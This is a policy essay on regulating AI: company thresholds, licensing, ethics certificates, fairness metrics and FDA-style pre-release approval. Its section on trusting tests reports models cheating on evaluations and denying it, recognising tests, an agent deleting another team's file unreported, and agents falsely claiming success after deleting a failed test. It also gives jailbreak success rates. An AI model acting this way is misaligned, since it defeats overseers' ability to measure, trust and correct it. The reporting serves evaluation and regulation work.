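Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They treat a licence as one option. The duties they consider possible range from disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspections that nuclear power stations face.

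Their main reason is that many of the dangers lie outside any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that are each fairly safe could also be dangerous together, for instance if one can act on its own and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after they leave the factory.

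Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new model". A developer can retrain a model slightly, combine it with another or connect it to new software, and lawmakers who regulate each new model have to decide which of these changes count as a new one. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, and sooner if it made a decision that carried serious risk.

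A company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They also expect a company-based threshold to need changing less often than a model-based one, but Anthropic's growth gives some reason to doubt this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the company spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If other developers' budgets grow similarly, a $1 billion threshold will soon cover firms well behind the frontier.

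The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto preferred to focus on models. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says they cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, because these might miss important developers. They thought training compute might be the most attractive option. LawAI agreed that compute was preferable for now, if combined with other measures. Spending on AI is a better guide than headcount, but it would still miss a firm that got strong results cheaply.

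Lawmakers can also decide which companies are covered based on the models they develop, and then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to it.

### Whether an agency could run the scheme

Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, ask whether each regulatory tool is technically feasible and whether an agency could carry it out. They find problems even with registration. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a rule requiring registration of dangerous models would be hard to apply. Users can also make a model more capable after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software, so a model that was exempt at release might later need to be registered.

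An agency would also have to check what developers told it. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules. Late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. Registering even a small share of the models on Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 120,000 when the article appeared, could also overwhelm an agency.

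The paper does identify uses for a register, which would give every covered system an identity so that officials could tell whether two accident reports concerned the same one. The paper also cites evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

Licensing also requires deciding what a model must do to pass. A crash test imitates the collisions cars have on the road, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. The paper suggests trying out new products under a regulator's supervision before imposing licences, so that both sides can learn what to test. It also raises the concern that licensing would favour large companies, which can bear the cost more easily.

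Their most basic doubt is whether a licence would address the cause of the harm. They compared ChatGPT's advice on starting a pandemic with what a reader could find on Wikipedia and judged the two substantially similar. If so, controls on laboratories and their suppliers might do more good than a licence for the model. They made that comparison in 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

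Whether an agency would have too many licences to handle depends on what triggers the licence requirement. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the top tier of the FRONTIER Act at roughly five companies, few enough for an agency to follow closely. Their claims would be easier to check, but the agency would still have to decide how safe a general-purpose model must be.

### Downloadable models and foreign developers

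Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone copy, alter and privately run the models. A licence could cover publication. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act counts open-source release as deployment, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and the FRONTIER Act's definition includes making a model available for copying. Most licence conditions stop working after publication, because the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or make them install a correction, and revoking the developer's licence does not affect those copies.

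Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace, a licence that covered only the newest models would keep those abilities out of private hands for about a year.

The US government could still limit the use of an unlicensed model that people could download. It could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, stop businesses from selling products built on it, and exclude it from federal contracts. Banks, hospitals and government departments would probably then avoid it, but these measures would not affect a criminal running a copy at home.

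The same measures would pressure a foreign developer only if it wanted American customers. Guha and colleagues expect US demand to encourage foreign companies to evade a burdensome licence. They also note that governments have turned to controlling hardware because software exports are so hard to track.

Belfield would allow only countries with a certified system of AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. Losing access to these chips could slow a country's AI development considerably. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But China can evidently build data centres with its own chips, and Belfield concedes that his plan becomes much less attractive if better methods reduce the computing power that training requires.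 MIRI estimates that better methods are reducing it quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict rules on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They propose investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and expect frontier models to help defend it.

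## What an ethics certificate would test

An examiner cannot check a principle as vague as "AI must be fair." Someone first has to turn it into a requirement, choose how to measure it, set a passing threshold and decide what evidence to accept.

### From a principle to a pass mark

For a program that reads job applications and picks people to interview, if the principle is fairness, the requirement might be that the program finds suitable applicants equally well in every ethnic group. The measure would be the true-positive rate, the share of suitable applicants that the program picks. The threshold might be a maximum gap of five percentage points between any two groups. For evidence, the developer could run the program on old applications from people whose later performance the employer knows.

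The table does the same for honesty and privacy. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Step | Fairness | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Finds suitable applicants equally well in every group | Never reports checking a reference that it did not check | Uses only the data it needs to choose between applicants |
| Measure | True-positive rate in each group | Share of reports containing a false claim | Number of unnecessary items of data |
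| Threshold | Gap of at most five percentage points | At most one report in 1,000 | Zero |
| Evidence | Trial on old applications | Comparison of reports with activity logs | Inspection of the program's inputs |

The privacy requirement comes from the principle of data minimisation in European data-protection law. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) applies it to hiring. An employer who wants the best candidate does not need to know anyone's religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, or whether they might take maternity leave. The fairness test, however, requires data on ethnic origin, because an examiner cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. The law would have to let the developer hold that data for testing while keeping it out of the program.

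The evidence for fairness is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the trial covers 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 500 suitable people in one and 200 in the other, and the program finds 80 per cent of them in both. Chance alone could move the measured gap by about 6.6 points in either direction, so a trial of this size could not reliably tell an even-handed program from one that exceeds the five-point limit. The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have done. "Suitable" usually means that a manager rated the person well, so if managers underrated one group, a program that copied their judgement could pass.

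### Why no system passes every fairness test

Now suppose the program also wrongly picks 20 per cent of the unsuitable applicants in each group. This is its false-positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants picked | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants picked | 100 | 160 |
| Total picked | 500 | 320 |
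| Share of those picked who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The program would pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail two others. It makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so it is fair by that standard. But when it picks someone, it is right 80 per cent of the time for group A and only half the time for group B, so interviewers might learn to distrust its choices from group B. It also picks 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B, a ratio of 64 per cent. US federal guidelines of 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

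The developer could try to make 80 per cent of the program's picks from group B correct too. To do this without missing more suitable people, it would have to cut the number of unsuitable people picked from that group from 160 to 40, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. An unsuitable applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable applicant from group B. If the developer could not make the program more accurate, it could only set a stricter threshold for group B, and the program would overlook more of that group's suitable applicants.

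Better engineering does not remove the conflict unless it removes the errors. Alexandra Chouldechova, writing about programs that predict reoffending in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how the quantities constrain one another:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × true-positive rate

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are suitable, and v is the share of picks that are right. If p differs between two groups while v and the true-positive rate are the same, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the program picks no unsuitable people or picks no suitable people.

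Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for programs that give each person a score, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The first is that 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 are suitable in each group, and likewise for other scores. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unsuitable people do too.

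If the scores mean what they appear to mean, the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it. If y is the average score of suitable people and x is the average score of unsuitable people, then x must equal 1 − y in group A, where half the people are suitable. In group B, where a fifth are, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the program never makes a mistake. An imperfect program can therefore meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal.

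Someone has to choose which condition to give up, and the choice depends on how each kind of error affects people. In hiring, overlooking a suitable applicant may mean that person misses out on a job, while picking an unsuitable one wastes the employer's time on an interview and perhaps takes a place from someone better. In policing, a false positive can bring an innocent person under suspicion. A statistician can calculate how many errors of one kind it takes to avoid one of the other, but can't calculate how many are worth accepting.

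A developer that chose its own criterion could pick one its product already met. Europe leaves much of the detail to technical standards bodies, which Veale and Borgesius, cited by Malgieri and Pasquale, say are not equipped to judge questions of civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these bodies would need money and new powers, but would use them until something better exists. It would be better for a legislature, or an agency acting on its instructions, to choose the criterion for each use and leave the measuring to examiners. Voters can remove legislators over such a choice, and legislators have made similar ones before. American law, for example, forbids lenders to use race, sex, marital status or religion in credit scoring, though that choice was easier because it left open how to divide the remaining errors.

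### Certifying the product or the company

A certificate can cover a product, such as the hiring program, or the way a company manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management. EVS, the Estonian standards body, calls it the first international standard for AI management systems in its introduction, *ISO/IEC 42001*. These systems are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to handle risks such as bias and breaches of privacy. Another standard, summarised in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

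An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor found an AI management system in place, not that any particular model keeps its errors below a limit. DQS, a company that sells certification, says the certificate does not by itself show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic (certified in January 2025), the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport among the early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The total number of certificates is harder to establish. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 certificates for the general quality standard, ISO 9001, and 96,709 for information security, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers.

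Evidence that certification improves AI is even scarcer. In *ISO 42001:2023*, the certifier Bureau Veritas promises lower risks and better decisions, and presents its certification of the Dubai Police as a business case. That certificate shows that the police have a system for managing AI, but not how often their AI makes mistakes. To measure the effect of certification, someone would have to compare the products of certified and uncertified organisations.

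The engineering association IEEE certifies individual products under its CertifAIEd programme. The applicant and the programme first agree on the scope, and then a profiling exercise determines which criteria apply. The criteria cover algorithmic bias, transparency, privacy and accountability. The applicant collects evidence, with feedback from an assessor, and writes a "Case for Ethics". A separate certifier reviews the file and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and a mark.

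A CertifAIEd certificate means that a product met the criteria selected for it, so two products with the same mark may have met different criteria. The process also relies heavily on documents that the applicant supplies. IEEE describes the mark modestly, as a demonstration of the organisation's "effort" to offer something more trustworthy. It cites the City of Vienna as an example of the programme in use, in an article by a data scientist at the city's own utility company. This example shows that an organisation can complete the process, but not that residents got a fairer service.

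A rejected job applicant would learn more from a product certificate than from a management certificate, because the product certificate concerns the program that rejected her. But it describes the version the certifier examined, and the developer may have changed the program since. A company with good procedures might catch a fault introduced by an update. An agency therefore has reason to ask for both certificates, as long as it does not accept the management certificate as proof about the product.

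### Unlawful until justified

Malgieri and Pasquale would put the burden of proof on the provider. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed that the law presume high-risk AI to be unlawful, and in a 2023 article they turned this presumption into a licensing scheme. They use the definition of "high-risk" in the EU's draft AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring, education, policing and access to public benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider would have to show that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public could read this justification or a summary of it, and audits or renewals would check whether the provider had kept its promises.

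They would start with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. Smaller firms would have lighter duties but no automatic exemption, since a start-up that scores students can do a lot of damage.

Malgieri and Pasquale's best argument is that a regulator who acts late can harm users. In 2023 the Italian data-protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they note that some users had come to depend on the products and suffered when they lost them. A review before launch would have avoided that harm.

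To decide whether a system is appropriate, the examiner must judge its use as well as its accuracy. A program could pass for one use and fail for another, even with the same error rate. For example, researchers found that people who searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have tiny tremors in their mouse movements, which only a computer could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license healthcare providers to use this inference for early diagnosis, but forbid it to firms, such as insurers, that would discriminate against the people it identified.

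Other supporters of licensing would use it far less. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested licences for frontier models, write in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. Few hiring programs would meet those conditions.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) questions whether chatbots need such rules. It argues that companies already have a reason to reduce errors and offensive content, because users can easily switch chatbots and check answers against other sources. Strict rules, it says, would keep new firms out and produce a "SorryGPT" that apologises instead of answering. This argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but it does not extend to job applicants rejected by a hiring program, because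 the employer is the customer and the applicants cannot switch to another program. The article also accepts that competition fails to protect privacy and copyright.

A more practical objection, raised in a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, is that setting up an agency and agreeing on standards for testing products before sale could take months or years. If high-risk AI is unlawful until an agency approves it, nobody can sell a new high-risk system until then. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest exempting applications already in use, which would ease the problem for existing products but give them an advantage over new ones.

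American courts might also object to licensing. Malgieri and Pasquale expect companies to claim that it restricts free speech, and they answer that cities can require permits for parades. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) infers from *Bell v. Burson*, a Supreme Court case about driving licences, that the government may have to give a company a hearing before taking its licence away, although a court would probably let the government act immediately in an emergency.

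Malgieri and Pasquale want the maker to prove that its system does not discriminate. They explain fairness partly as respect for people's expectations and the absence of manipulation, but they do not choose between the competing measures of error. When base rates differ between groups, every imperfect system fails at least one of these measures, so an official could always find a ground for refusal. The burden of proof is fair to the maker only if the regulator names the measure in advance.

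### How far an examiner can trust the tests

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to 100 per cent, because the scores no longer distinguish between them. Saturation matters less for a certification test, which all models can be expected to pass, just as every new car is supposed to pass its brake test. An examiner has more reason to worry about how the models passed.

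*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security firm Dreadnode, examined 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the testing system's files. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating but did not end it. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark, Cybench, had suggested that cheating was rare. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 per cent of the logs it checked.

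Britain's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five models tested on the institute's cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If an examiner misses the cheating, a model may get a certificate it does not deserve on a test of competence, or look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking ability.

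A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The notes to Wilson's podcast *What I learned from cheating clankers* (2026) list an investigation by Anthropic into whether its models recognise BrowseComp, a test of web research. If a model recognised an examiner's test, its good conduct during the test would be weak evidence of good conduct afterwards.

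An examiner can also count how often AI agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

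Differences that large would be useful to a regulator, but results near a threshold would be harder to judge. Suppose a certificate allowed cheating in up to 5 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be above or below the limit. An agency that followed Malgieri and Pasquale would refuse the certificate until more runs had narrowed the range. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, and a certificate for Anthropic's management could not reveal this difference between the two products.

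A good result on one test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Readers could not see this difference from a single mark for "ethical AI".

Records of real use avoid the problem of a model recognising a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. Such records exist only once people are using a product, so they can support renewing a licence but not issuing a first certificate.

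### Named dangers or ethics in general

Gray Swan separates catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, from general ones, such as bias and harmful content. The distinction matters for certification because nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help make a nerve agent, so an examiner can ask how often the safeguards fail. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon.

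Setting the pass threshold for a model's safeguards is a moral choice. If each attempt to get past them had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of getting through. A developer could make the safeguards stricter, but the model might then refuse more students and chemists with legitimate questions. People who agree on what the safeguards should prevent can still disagree about how much of this inconvenience is justified.

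Countries may not share the same ethical aims. Malgieri and Pasquale describe how their credit-scoring rules differ. American lenders must not penalize applicants for receiving public assistance. Germany, France and the United Kingdom exclude political opinions and trade union membership, and Germany and the United Kingdom also exclude health. China's rules for generative AI include a list of prohibited content that few democracies would adopt. An "ethical" credit score or chatbot would therefore have to meet different standards in different countries, and a certificate from one would be of limited use in another.

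This is a good reason to let a regulator block frontier models only for a few named dangers, as Amodei proposes. But if certification covered only those dangers, it would miss the hiring program, although biased hiring is far more common than chemical attacks. An agency could instead issue a narrow certificate for the program. It would state that the program finds suitable applicants in two named groups at rates within five percentage points of each other, and give the date and size of the trial. Someone who preferred a different definition of fairness would still know which one the program had met.

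## Approval before release: the case for it and the cost of delay and error

The United States adopted pre-market approval for drugs after a new liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company had checked the medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent 633 crates of it around the country. It contained a poison used in antifreeze. Under a 1906 law, the government could inspect and remove drugs only once they were on sale. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts this history and sets out a detailed plan for applying the same kind of rule to frontier models.

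Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval as combining the power to make a firm test its product with the power to stop the firm from going further if the results are not good enough. Each power makes the other more useful, because a firm follows the regulator's instructions for a trial to get the results it needs for approval, and those results let the regulator make an informed decision.

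### From drug trials to model tests

A drug manufacturer first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It must then submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which can take up to 30 days to review them. Phase I trials look for toxic effects in healthy people, and Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in people who have the disease. The manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on an end point, the result that will count as success. If that result would take years to appear, the agency may accept a substitute, such as a smaller tumour instead of longer survival. Together, the trials can take as long as a decade.

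The manufacturer submits the results in an enormous file, and the FDA's reviewers have six to ten months to decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can demand more trials, change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

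Salvador's plan follows a similar sequence, although it borrows most of its details from the way the FAA certifies aircraft.

| Stage | Drug | AI model under Salvador's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | Manufacturer applies to test the drug on people | Developer applies to train any model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Early tests | Phase I: toxic effects in healthy people | Tests of unfinished versions saved during training |
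| Main tests | Phases II and III: safety and effectiveness in patients | Developer's tests against an agreed list of requirements; agency repeats a sample |
| Decision | FDA approves the drug for stated uses, or refuses | Board of officials and outside experts approves release under stated conditions, or refuses |
| After release | More trials, reports of side effects, withdrawal | Repeated tests, incident reports, inspections, suspension |

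Before training, the developer would forecast how capable the model will be at several points during training, and the forecast would determine how much security the model needs. A developer that overestimated would pay for unnecessary protection. If it underestimated, it might have to stop training. For example, the board could order a pause if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through.

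During the months of training, the agency and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and on a test for each. This would save time, because the tests could begin as soon as training ended. The agency would have full access to the model and could keep some of its own tests secret.

The hardest part of approval before release is writing the requirements. American aircraft rules are very exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. A new design can bring extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador wants the requirements for AI to be similarly specific but does not offer a list. He considers the difficulty of writing one perhaps the greatest threat to the idea.

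### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's fixed composition, recommended dose or target disease, and its developer may never make a claim specific enough to test. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) therefore finds that drug-style approval suits finished applications better than the general models underneath them. A program that looks for tumours on scans, for example, could go through something like a clinical trial. For the general model, the institute would at least require the developer to document what it built and which data it used, and it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

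Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard measures of liver damage and can estimate from large samples how often it will occur. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. Some dangers are easy to name but hard to assign a probability to. Others may not have occurred to anyone, and tests are of little help with those. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

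Testing has improved since then. A reviewer could use results such as Gray Swan's finding that about one attempt in 70 got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical weapons. But that figure measures how often the safeguards fail, and the reviewer would also need to know how many people will try to get past them and how many of those could build the weapon.

Unlike a drug that fails its trials and is never sold, a trained model can cause harm without being released, because it can be stolen or its developer can use it internally. A rule that applies only at release may therefore come too late, which is why Salvador would also require approval before training. It is also harder to sell an unapproved drug than to use an unapproved model. AI has few intermediaries like the doctors and insurers who can refuse to prescribe a drug or pay for it even after the FDA has approved it.

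Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier models might not exist yet. They mainly doubt that an agency could enforce the rules and that anyone has reliable indicators of catastrophic risk. Salvador is more hopeful, partly because few firms can afford to train the largest models and all of them develop models in roughly the same way.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

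If the agency had to approve every update to a released model, it would delay repairs along with other changes, but exempting all updates would soon make the original approval nearly meaningless.

Medical regulators have a partial answer in the predetermined change control plan, which Guha and colleagues describe as a way to approve future updates along with a medical device. Such a plan might let the manufacturer of the tumour program retrain it on new scans from the same type of scanner, as long as the program missed no more tumours than before on a fixed set of test scans.

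The plan works because the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and how to check that nothing has got worse. A plan for a chatbot might allow the developer to close a loophole that let users get instructions for a weapon, but not to give the chatbot control of a bank account. Checking the update would be harder than for the scanner program, because retraining a general model to fix one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. The developer would have to repeat tests that seem unrelated to the repair.

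Under a similar proposal from Salvador, a developer would tell the agency before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem. The model would normally stay available while the agency checked a sample of the earlier tests, and the size of the sample would depend on the size of the change. Salvador would also have the agency and the developer retest unchanged models, because new software built around a model can make it more capable.

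### What approval can do that later enforcement cannot

A company has the most reason to cooperate with a regulator before it gets permission to sell its product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which the manufacturers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. Fines are often a poor substitute for the power to refuse approval because, as the AI Now Institute observes, a large technology company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

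The need for future approvals also gives a company a reason to behave well. A drug firm makes most of its profit from new products, so it needs to keep the regulator's trust. Salvador expects the same of AI developers, whose models soon become outdated. He suggests that this pressure is weaker in aviation, where companies seldom need a new design approved, and that this may help explain why Boeing was willing to try to evade the rules when it certified the 737 MAX.

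Approval can also produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise fund. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI developer today can run its own safety tests, choose how to score them and publish what it likes, but under an approval rule it would have to convince a regulator. The institute would also require developers to show the benefits of their products, which policymakers have given less attention than the harms.

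The argument from irreversible harm applies to only some models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it or switch it off if it gives bad legal advice. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and switching off a model does nothing about a virus that someone has already made with its help. Approval before release is therefore most valuable when withdrawing the model later would do little to limit the harm.

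### When a review is worth the delay

A regulator that approves products before release can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a harmful product through, and a false refusal blocks or delays a sound one. The regulator could avoid all false approvals by refusing everything, so it has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

Suppose a model has a chance q of being harmful, and a harmful model would do damage H if released. A review detects a harmful model with probability s. It wrongly refuses a sound model with probability f, and the public then loses the model's whole value, V. A sound model that passes arrives d days late, and each day of delay costs the public a benefit b. The review is worth having if

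q × s × H > (1 − q) × [(1 − f) × d × b + f × V]

The left side is the damage the review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from delaying or refusing sound models. The daily benefit b should include only what the new model adds to existing ones, since people can keep using those while they wait.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a harmful model would cause $100 billion of damage, and a review catches half of all harmful models. The review also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of sound models, each worth $5 billion. It takes 30 days, the longest period that Trump's voluntary order of 2026 allows for testing, and each day of delay costs $10 million. The review prevents an expected $500 million of damage at a cost of about $390 million, so it is worth having. If the chance of harm is only 0.5 per cent, the expected benefit falls to $250 million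 while the cost hardly changes, so the review is no longer worth having.

Most of that cost comes from delay. With a 1 per cent chance of harm, the review is worthwhile only if it takes no more than about 41 days. A six-month review, the fast end of the FDA's range, would cost about $1.8 billion.

These figures also imply that most refusals would be mistakes. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would be harmful, and the review would stop 50 of them. It would also refuse 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. Four out of five rejected developers could truthfully say that their model was safe, even though the review did more good than harm overall. The agency running it would find it hard to keep political support, especially if nobody saw the disasters it had prevented.

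Nobody knows q or H for a frontier model, and the answer depends heavily on both. The table shows how likely harm must be for the review to be worthwhile, with the other figures unchanged.

| Damage if a harmful model gets out | Chance of harm at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 7.3% |
| $100 billion | 0.78% |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% |

Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions about approval before release because one is thinking of a serious cyberattack and the other of a pandemic. Someone free to assume any amount of damage can justify any review, however slow. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific imagined outcome should not automatically lead to the most restrictive rule. But treating an unmeasured risk as zero is also a mistake.

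An agency can at least make its reviews faster and more accurate. If a review took five days, wrongly refused one sound model in 200 and still caught half of the harmful models, it would break even at a 0.15 per cent chance of harm, and so be worth having under a much wider range of beliefs about the danger. The agency could also reserve long reviews for models with new and dangerous abilities and let minor updates through quickly.

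Earlier experience could narrow the range for q. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains Bayesian analysis, which combines a new trial's results with what is already known, such as the results of past trials, to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The FDA has had guidance on such methods for medical devices since 2010, and its draft guidance now covers their use in the main analysis of drug trials. An AI regulator would have less to start from, because the absence of disasters from a developer's last three models is weak evidence about a fourth that can do things the others could not.

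A developer that expects a strict review may build a safer model, in which case few models will fail and the review will look unnecessary. The cost of testing also affects which products firms submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a late-stage drug trial at about $200 million. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, a firm indifferent to risk would put one through a trial only if approval were worth more than $8 billion. The paper suggests that the FDA could therefore relax its standard for less lucrative drugs.

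Testing an AI model may cost little compared with the value of approval. If testing cost $10 million and approval was worth $5 billion, a developer would have reason to submit any model with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of passing, and to try again if it failed. An AI regulator could not rely on the cost of testing to deter developers from submitting bad models, so it would need secret tests, limits on resubmission or penalties for false evidence.

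### What drug regulation has cost

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of approval is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 amendments. These required proof that drugs worked, gave the FDA control over clinical testing and removed the time limit on its decisions. Using data from before the change, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected it forward to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared under the old law.

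The United States introduced about 41 new drugs a year before the 1962 change. The model predicted about the same number afterward, but the actual average was 16. The number also fell relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Having fewer drugs would harm patients only if some of the missing ones were useful, so Peltzman estimated what patients had lost by going without good drugs and saved by not buying bad ones. He checked the results against experts' ratings of the drugs. He found that the losses were much larger than the savings, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

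This is serious evidence that a stricter rule can cost the public more than it saves, but it has limits. The model rests on 15 years of data, and something besides the rule could have changed after 1962. The article leaves out effects on safety. It also compares two versions of approval, because the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs before 1962. Under the old law, the agency had kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. Peltzman's result is therefore stronger evidence against making approval too demanding than against requiring approval at all.

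Critics of the FDA often point to heart drugs such as beta-blockers, which lower blood pressure. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, an article on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, says that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. It also says that the FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat from 1962 to 1975, both after long delays. These gaps do not show how many people died for lack of a drug, since some patients could take older ones. The article credits new management in the responsible FDA division with helping to clear the backlog, so at least part of the delay came from how that division worked.

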